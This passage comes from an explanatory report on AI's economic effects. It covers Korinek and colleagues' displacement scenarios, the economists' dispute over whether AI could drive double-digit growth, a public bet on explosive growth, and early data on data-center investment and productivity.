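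Errors in the exposure ratings would also hide a relationship between exposure and employment. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a replication in which ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rated jobs using the original instructions, and the models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The survey result is therefore a good reason not to treat exposure ratings as employment forecasts, but it is weak evidence that exposure has no effect on employment.

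### How the model by Korinek and colleagues works

Exposure ratings cannot show how many people would have to change occupations or what they would earn. The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 calculates both for each month until the start of 2030. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI that the model covers. Anthropic also supplied some of the data, including records of how people use Claude. Outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

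The model divides workers into two groups. The first is cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers and include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second is all other occupations, including construction, transport, cleaning and personal care. In the model, AI directly affects only the cognitive group. This division is crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that presents the model, lists nursing among the less exposed jobs that a displaced programmer might switch to, but the model counts registered nurses as cognitive workers.

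Five inputs describe AI. In the substantial scenario, they have these values at the start of 2030:

1. AI can affect 30 percent of the tasks that people do, weighted by pay.
2. People and firms use it 40 percent of the time on those tasks, or for 12 percent of all the work that people used to do.
3. Where they use it, productivity is 57 percent higher.
4. AI does the work alone in 75 percent of these cases and helps a worker in the rest. It therefore automates 9 percent of the work.
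5. For every four tasks that AI automates, one new task for cognitive workers appears. These new tasks replace 2.25 of the 9 percent, so people lose 6.75 percent on balance.

Cheaper cognitive work also increases demand for it, but by less than in the app developer example. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5. When AI helps workers do a task faster, the economy uses about half the saved labor to do more of that task and releases the other half. Most released workers have to look for jobs in the other group, where demand rises because the economy produces more. In Anthropic's example, faster design and permitting could lead to more construction projects, which need more construction workers.

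Automation also requires capital, such as computers and data centers. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the price of renting capital. In the substantial scenario, that price rises by 4.6 percent, and the owners of capital receive part of the productivity gain. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. At the new price, it is only 1.9 percent higher, even before the model accounts for unemployment.

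Wages for cognitive workers then adjust slowly. As demand for their work falls, some lower wage would keep all of them employed, but the actual wage closes only half the gap to that level in a year. Meanwhile, firms are unwilling to employ all of them at the current wage, so they first stop replacing workers who quit and then lay off any remaining surplus.

Displaced workers search for new jobs in both groups, but in normal times an hour spent searching in the other group is worth only 17 percent of an hour in their own. Korinek and colleagues base this figure on data showing that one in seven people who find a job after unemployment switches groups. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office workers, and because many people would be searching at once. On Anthropic's page,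 2.5 of every 100 workers lose cognitive jobs by 2030 in the substantial scenario. Of these, 1.8 have moved to the other group and 0.7 still need to move.

### The three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
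| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated tasks | | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of a search outside one's group | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of needed new jobs that other occupations advertise each month | | 10% | 25% | 50% |

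The last input makes the more dramatic scenarios milder. If employers outside cognitive work advertised new jobs as slowly in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, more people would be unemployed.

The results are for the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are differences from the path without AI, except the one for cognitive employment, which is the change since mid-2026.

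| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
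| Total labor income | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive employment | | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten months of extra growth over four years, and very few people lose their jobs because of it. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labor share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Still, the unemployment rate is 4.6 percent, which would not be unusual today.

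In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In a story about the model, NPR (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Electricians and care workers earn a third more than they would without AI, because their work is scarce relative to everything else the economy produces.

Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Ordinary unemployment figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with any of the scenarios.

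### Why workers' total income barely changes

Suppose the economy would produce 100 in 2030 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132. Workers' share falls to 45 percent, but because the economy is larger, they still receive about 60. Owners receive the other 72, about 80 percent more than they would without AI.

The changes in the labor share and GDP cancel out only because of the particular assumptions, above all how strongly the capital stock responds to the price of capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with other values for this response. Multiplying the labor share by GDP in each case gives workers' total income.

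| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its price | GDP | Labor share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% (main estimate) | +32.4% | 45.2% | About the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited capital at the old price | +43.3% | 49.1% | +17% |

If capital is hard to expand, its owners can charge more for it, and workers as a whole lose. The main value of 3 percent is half of a long-run estimate but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues chose it because investors around the world can finance data centers, which companies can build in a year or two. Shortages of power or chips would move the result toward the first row.

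A large amount of income also shifts between workers, even though the total is unchanged. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less than they would without AI, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. To make up the cognitive workers' loss, the government would have to pay them about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what it spends on Social Security and Medicare. The economy could afford this because its gain is almost three times their loss, but Korinek and colleagues note that people who lost out from technology and trade in the past mostly received no such compensation.

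Workers' losses can be harder to compensate when AI is less capable. In one variant, AI has the reach, use and productivity gain of the substantial scenario, but it automates as much of its work and creates as few new tasks as in the extreme scenario, and displaced workers find it as hard to switch occupations. Capital is also hard to expand. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but workers' total income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. When a task is automated, a worker loses the whole wage for it even if the machine is only slightly cheaper, so a small saving leaves little money to compensate the worker.

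### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends on how quickly wages fall. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took about seven years to adjust halfway, unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent, while those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI.

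Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about how quickly wages adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests slow adjustment. But new hires' pay responds quickly to productivity, and displaced workers often accept 10 to 20 percent less. The researchers chose a middle speed because they expect wages to fall faster when a shock is large and obviously permanent. The figure of nearly one in five is therefore much less certain than the prediction that cognitive workers would lose a great deal through lower pay, unemployment or both.

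The model also assumes that nobody leaves the labor force because of AI, so it counts a 60-year-old accountant who would retire after being laid off as unemployed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues instead expected labor force participation to fall substantially and unemployment to rise only a little.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues call the model "a stark simplification of a complex reality" and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. An electrician's pay would be much less secure if robots could wire houses. They also omit recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks and any fall in demand caused by job losses. Anthropic adds that the model contains no policy response.

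Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, emphasizes the criticism that the model leaves out a fall in demand. It calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone would buy it. If laid-off workers spend less, other firms lose sales and may lay off more people. This could make the extreme scenario considerably worse, but it might not, because total income is a third higher and central banks can cut interest rates. Much would depend on how much of their new income the owners of capital spent. Gizmodo objects that the model also ignores the possible collapse of an AI investment bubble, which could put people out of work even if AI itself replaced few of them.

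Another objection is that the model exaggerates how hard it would be to shift employment between occupations. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that a retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing instead of accounting. The model allows for little of this, because new workers join each group in proportion to its current size. If careers last 40 years, about 9 percent of workers retire between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is more than twice the fall in cognitive employment in the substantial scenario, but less than half the fall in the extreme one. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and entry would have little effect by 2030 and would matter more over ten years.

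Tabarrok also proposes helping workers by taxing consumption more and labor less. With a labor share of 45 percent, moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from labor to consumption would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. But the relief would go to everyone with a job, including those whose wages had risen by a third, and the unemployed would still need direct payments.

The model's starting labor share of 60 percent is also open to question. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the actual share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures probably use different definitions, since 60 percent is a conventional value for the whole economy. Starting at 53 percent would reduce the first estimate of the productivity gain by about an eighth, because AI would save on a smaller wage bill.

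Some economists who read the draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model largely rules out growth in the cognitive group because of its assumption that demand for cheaper tasks rises by less than their cost falls, as it does for the payroll clerks. If cognitive work as a whole is more like app development, employment could hold up much better, at least where AI helps people instead of replacing them.

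Other reviewers thought the modest scenario too low, and some evidence supports them. The model assumes that AI was doing 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, which would mean it was saving at most 1.4 percent of working time. Respondents to Suh and Oh's Korean survey already reported saving about 2 percent.

Several critics object to the extreme scenario instead. Some reviewers saw it as a thought experiment, and Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. The scenario requires AI's share of the economy's work to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, doubling about every nine and a half months.

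## Whether AI could raise growth to ten percent a year or more

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth is 15 percent in the final year, and some people in the AI industry expect such rates to last. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several of these predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner mentions 30 percent and beyond in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings in a decade would require only about 15 percent.

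Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they agree that standard growth theory does not rule it out. The dispute is therefore about whether the real economy will meet the theory's conditions for such growth.

### Why growth theory allows it

Machines today need people to work with them. If capital receives a third of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent (2 to the power of 1/3 is about 1.26). Each further machine adds less than the one before, so an economy can't keep growing just by building more machines.

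Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how this would change if machines could do everything that workers do. Today's economy produces

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labor. With machines *M* that can replace any worker, this becomes

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

An economy can't quickly produce more people, but it can use part of its output to build more *M*. Doubling both kinds of machine then roughly doubles output, so the economy can build twice as many new machines the next year.

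How fast such an economy grows depends on what the machines cost and how much of its output it invests:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the economy invests 20 percent of output, uses $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year. If the same figures held without any workers, $100 of machines would produce $40 a year. The economy would invest $8 of that, but $5 would replace worn-out machines. The remaining $3 would add to the stock of machines, so output would grow by 3 percent a year. Replacing labor removes an obstacle to fast growth but doesn't guarantee it. If $100 of machines produced $80 a year, growth would be 11 percent. It would be 27 percent if the economy also invested 40 percent of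 its output.

Automated research could provide those more productive machines. If AI makes discoveries as well as goods, *A* grows faster, each dollar of machines produces more, and the growth rate rises. Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If some of the work still requires people, it can become a bottleneck that limits growth.

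Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind and find that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. The effect of automating research alone is more ambiguous, because discoveries may become harder to make as the easy ones run out, and people would still have to turn them into goods. Even with full automation, inputs that nobody can reproduce, such as land, may replace labor as the bottleneck.

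Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can replace workers in most jobs. The supply of AI workers could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time would itself raise output a great deal. There would also be increasing returns to scale, because doubling the number of workers and machines would double output with existing technology, and the additional researchers would improve the technology and raise output further. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth.

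*Explosive growth from AI automation* defines "explosive" as growth of world output above 30 percent a year and puts the chance of it by the end of this century at about even. The paper also warns against much confidence in this estimate, which comes from applying models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. Moll and Imas make no claims about 2080 or 2100, so they and the paper could both be right.

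### The limit set by tasks that stay expensive

If AI makes some tasks very cheap but leaves others expensive, the expensive ones can limit output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily the economy can use more of a cheap task in place of an expensive one.

Consider an economy that uses only labor. It has 100 workers, 50 doing office tasks and 50 doing manual tasks, and it spends the same amount on each. The elasticity is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two amounts of work, each measured relative to its starting level:

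output = 2 / (1/office work + 1/manual work)

Now suppose AI lets each office worker do ten times as much, which cuts the cost of office tasks to a tenth. The economy needs fewer people in offices, so 26 of the 50 move to manual jobs. The 24 who stay do 4.8 times as much office work as the original 50 did (24 × 10 / 50). Together, the 76 manual workers do about 1.5 times as much manual work as before. Output rises to about 2.3 times its old level.

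If office tasks become free, all 100 workers can do manual tasks. Manual work doubles, the office term in the formula disappears, and output is 2 / (1/2), or four times its old level. Output then stops rising, because office tasks already cost nothing and no office workers are left to move. If the fourfold rise takes 15 years, it adds about 9.7 percent a year to output (4 to the power of 1/15, minus 1). After that, any growth has to come from other sources.

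#### Why Hulten's theorem fails here

Hulten's theorem weights each productivity gain by the task's share of spending, which is 50 percent in this example. For a large gain, economists usually apply it in logarithms. Half of ln 10 is 1.15, and *e* raised to that power is 3.2, so the predicted output is 3.2 times its original level, well above the true 2.3. The prediction is too high because the share falls as office tasks get cheaper. People buy more of them, but not ten times more, so spending on them shrinks and further improvements matter less.

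| Cost of office tasks | Actual output (start = 1) | Output by the formula | Office tasks' share of spending afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 1.053 | 1.054 | 49% |
| Half | 1.37 | 1.41 | 41% |
| One tenth | 2.3 | 3.2 | 24% |
| One hundredth | 3.3 | 10 | 9% |
| Free | 4 | Unlimited | 0% |

The error is negligible for a 10 percent saving, so the formula works for gains as small as Acemoglu's. For large savings, the result also depends on which version of the formula an economist uses. Adding up cost savings, as in the insurance example, gives a saving of 45 percent and output of 1.8 times its old level. That output figure is too low because the calculation assumes that the economy keeps using the two kinds of task in their old proportions, even though one now costs a tenth as much.

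#### Above and below one

Changing the elasticity changes the answer enormously. The next table keeps the same economy and again lets workers move freely.

| Elasticity | Output if half of tasks become ten times cheaper | Output if they become free | Yearly growth if they become free over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9.7% |
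| 0.75 | 2.7 | 16 | 20% |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 2 | 5.5 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of one, the cheap tasks keep half of all spending, and the logarithmic formula is exact. Above one, their share of spending rises as they get cheaper, so the economy relies less and less on the expensive tasks. Below one, there is a ceiling on output, which is much higher at 0.75 than at 0.3. The elasticity matters much less when the cost of the cheap tasks falls tenfold than when it falls to zero.

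The ceiling on output also rises steeply as fewer tasks need people. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise to four times its old level if half of the tasks still need people, and to a hundred times if only a tenth do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

Some of the remaining human work may not limit growth. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which output can't keep expanding, from supplementary work, which growth does not require. If AI could do all the bottleneck work, people might still work as comedians or chess players without holding back the rest of the economy.

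### What is known about the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity across all tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based largely on estimates of how easily firms substitute between capital and labor. They cite a review of many studies that finds an average of 0.3, and newer papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity across tasks, because firms can also automate more tasks when labor becomes expensive, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

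They find further evidence in spending on computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com era but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have kept rising as computing got cheaper.

This evidence makes a value below one plausible for the economy so far, but it is too imprecise for a forecast. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the ceiling from modest to very high. Most of the data also come from periods of moderate price changes, when computers could not do most of what people did. If AI can, cheap computing may replace the expensive tasks instead of making them scarcer.

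Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. For cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain is 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 percent with 0.5.

These examples assume that the people whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other work. In the two-task economy, that assumption would reduce the gain from fourfold to twofold. If the cognitive workers in Jones and Tonetti's example moved to the remaining human tasks, which receive another third of GDP, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 18. Their small estimates therefore apply to an economy where workers have not yet moved to other tasks.

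### How fast the bottlenecks could disappear

Growth forecasts also depend on how quickly new tasks become automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and that makers of computers and electronics have automated about 4 percent a year since 1987. Machines also improved faster than people at a given task, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in business as a whole and 9.5 in the computer and electronics industry.

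By a rough calculation, growth of 10 percent a year would require automating about 6.5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, or 4.7 percent if it is 0.5. These rates are three to four times the historical rate. The calculation assumes that automated tasks become free and that workers move to the tasks that remain. In practice, automated tasks would still need machines and power, so these rates are minimums.

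Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation speeds up because machines also help to produce ideas:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent after ten years and approaches 10 percent after twenty. Income becomes infinite within about 40 years unless some essential tasks always need people.

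The second simulation starts in 2020, when the actual economy was not growing nearly that fast, so its pace is more informative than its dates.

The two futures differ because the feedback from output to research is stronger in one than in the other. In the model, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more research. The resulting ideas eventually raise output per person by 0.95 percent in the business simulation and by 2.06 percent in the computer simulation. In the business simulation, each round of feedback is therefore slightly smaller than the last, and growth settles at 19 percent a year in the very distant future. In the computer simulation, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes, though the tasks that people still do delay the explosion by decades.

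The historical estimates behind these simulations are sensitive to the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each period. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection, that the model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no digital workers that firms can add as fast as they can build computers. Including targeted research and digital workers would weaken the bottlenecks, though Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with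 them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones assumes.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
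3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

Although they are "extremely bullish" about AI itself, they expect some of these to fail. They suggest that people who work in AI may be extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

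The assumption about spending is closely related to the elasticity. In the two-task economy, office tasks fell from 50 to 24 percent of spending when they became ten times cheaper, but spending can also shift because people get richer. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, Imas argues that when AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human having made or provided them. A robot that plays the violin perfectly wouldn't satisfy an audience that wants to hear a human play. Better technology can't remove this kind of bottleneck, so it is one of the more persuasive reasons to doubt that AI could raise growth to ten percent a year.

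A lack of buyers is a less convincing obstacle. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's site, describes the writer Martin Ford's argument that an automated economy must decline because people who live on wages are also its customers. However, demand need not fall if the owners of capital spend or invest what they gain. Investment is more likely to be a problem, since firms won't build machines unless they expect to sell the output.

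Cyberattacks would have to be huge and frequent to keep growth in single digits. If an economy was otherwise growing by 10 percent and attacks destroyed 5 percent of its output, growth that year would fall to about 4.5 percent but could return to 10 percent the next year. Jones points out that weak links make such damage more likely, because when every link is essential, an attacker has to break only one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering might therefore do serious harm long before it brings most of its benefits.

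Double-digit growth may not require all five assumptions. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production can speed up growth dramatically without automated research, so the fifth assumption may be unnecessary if the first three hold completely. The assumptions are also likely to hold or fail together, because AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could very probably do research too. Treating them as independent would therefore make double-digit growth seem less likely than it is. For example, if each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would come out at only 17 percent.

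#### The 4 to 5 percent baseline

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect slower growth than that even under rapid AI progress. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate, since even becoming twice as rich by then takes less than 5 percent a year. Growth would also have to build up gradually. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for incomes to double by year 15.

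This exercise helps prevent careless use of growth rates, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do. Intuitions about plausible levels of wealth come from an economy in which labor was scarce, and AI might end that scarcity.

RAND, a research organization, reaches a similar range by simulation. It finds that autonomous AI, which can completely replace workers, raises annual GDP growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points more than AI that only assists them, with a median of 2.6. If growth were 2 percent with assistive AI, it would be about 5 to 6 percent with autonomous AI. RAND regards its result as an upper bound on the economic benefits because it assumes that the AI is safe and that companies deploy it successfully.

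### Replies from automated research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case that growth could accelerate soon. New ideas get harder to find, an obstacle that growth economists take seriously, but the paper argues that automated research can overcome it through two feedback loops. Better technology in one field helps research in others, including research on AI itself, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

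An invented example shows why the combination of more productive AI researchers and more computers matters. Suppose that each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the one before. If the doubling also makes AI researchers twice as productive, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. If the richer economy also has twice as many computers to run them on, research output quadruples. Each doubling then takes only three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes eight years in total, and technology in the model becomes infinite at that point.

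Economists call such a point a singularity. A real economy would run out of energy or materials before reaching it, but the equations can still indicate when growth would become very fast. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Their column on the same research, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones.

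This result challenges the idea that AI has to spread through the whole economy before growth can accelerate. Davidson and colleagues find that it holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Software research can advance quickly inside a few companies, but automating laboratories, factories and construction sites requires building and installing equipment. Someone who doubts that this equipment will be in place within a decade can accept the model and still expect single-digit growth.

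Models can also produce very fast growth with an elasticity below one. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, finds that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, even with an elasticity of about 0.6. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the labor-only economy, an elasticity of 0.6 would let output rise at most 2.4 times if 30 percent of tasks became free, an increase that would take about five years at 20 percent growth. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise with a given set of automated tasks, but not how fast it reaches that limit. Growth can therefore stay high only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the two sides disagree mostly about how quickly that will happen.

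### The bet

According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs. Some of them have agreed to test their views with a wager from August 2026, whose terms appear in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Andrew Ho, but not Imas, have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

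MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year. The rise is measured from the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 88 and then rebounded to 102, it would have grown 16 percent from its low point but only 2 percent under the terms of the bet. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics someday include them in the population.

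At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side of the bet makes money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side does if it is below. This break-even point is not anyone's forecast. Money would also matter less to most people after explosive growth, which makes betting on fast growth less attractive. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

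The bet will not settle the question of double-digit growth, because its threshold is 15 percent and its deadline comes several years before the end of the period Moll and Imas write about. If GDP per person grew by 12 percent every year from 2028 to 2033, Moll would win the bet even though growth had exceeded 10 percent, which he and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

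## What economic data and past forecasts show so far

The bet on explosive growth may not be settled until 2033, but four years of data have accumulated since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They show a construction boom, rapid growth in AI use, and effects on productivity and employment that are still small. Some forecasts from those years can also now be checked, though most were about what AI would be able to do and very few were about the economy.

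### The effect of building AI

AI adds to GDP even before anyone uses it, because spending to build and equip data centers counts as investment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman puts this spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He used a Federal Reserve model to calculate how the economy would have developed if the spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been otherwise.

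Imports account for most of the difference. About 75 percent of the extra spending pays for foreign goods, mainly computers, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Extra spending worth 1.3 percent of US GDP therefore raises GDP directly by only about 0.3 percent (1.3 × 0.25). Construction workers then spend their wages, which adds to demand, but higher interest rates hold back home building. These later effects must roughly cancel out, since the model's total is also 0.3 percent.

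The rise in AI stocks has added a similar amount, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that the two effects together have raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure, Furman's earlier calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That calculation compares the increase in this spending with the increase in GDP. It doesn't subtract imported equipment or estimate what would have happened without the boom. Furman noted at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, so other industries would have grown faster.

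Estimates that compare the economy with one without the boom are closer together. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global put the effect at about 0.5 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, using a broader definition that includes power plants, software and research. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that the effect would be about 0.6 percent if official statistics fully counted the spending of the five largest technology companies. Furman's lower figure may be too low because, as he acknowledges in *What If?*, the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly. It may instead be too high, since trade data suggest that the import share could exceed 75 percent.

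Construction can raise growth only while spending keeps rising. According to Furman, if above-trend spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, its effect on GDP will settle at about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

Fast growth in 2026 is weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent. But consumer spending also grew, at 3.8 percent, and imports of AI-related goods held growth back.

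### The effect of using AI

Most of the models and surveys in the earlier sections are about the gains from using AI, which are much harder to find in the data. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence, mostly as of June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that the effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI had spread, so AI is unlikely to be the cause. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

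AI's effect on prices is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has made memory chips and other components more expensive, and that software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features. These increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

Workers' reports suggest that AI should already have raised productivity somewhat. Vistage, a business coaching company, describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI was saving 1.6 percent of all US work hours in early 2025. If workers used all of that time productively, labor productivity would be up to 1.3 percent higher than before ChatGPT, or about half a percentage point a year. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. In examples that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, labor productivity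 rose by 0.9 percent in one recent year and fell by 1.4 percent in the next.

### Employment of young workers

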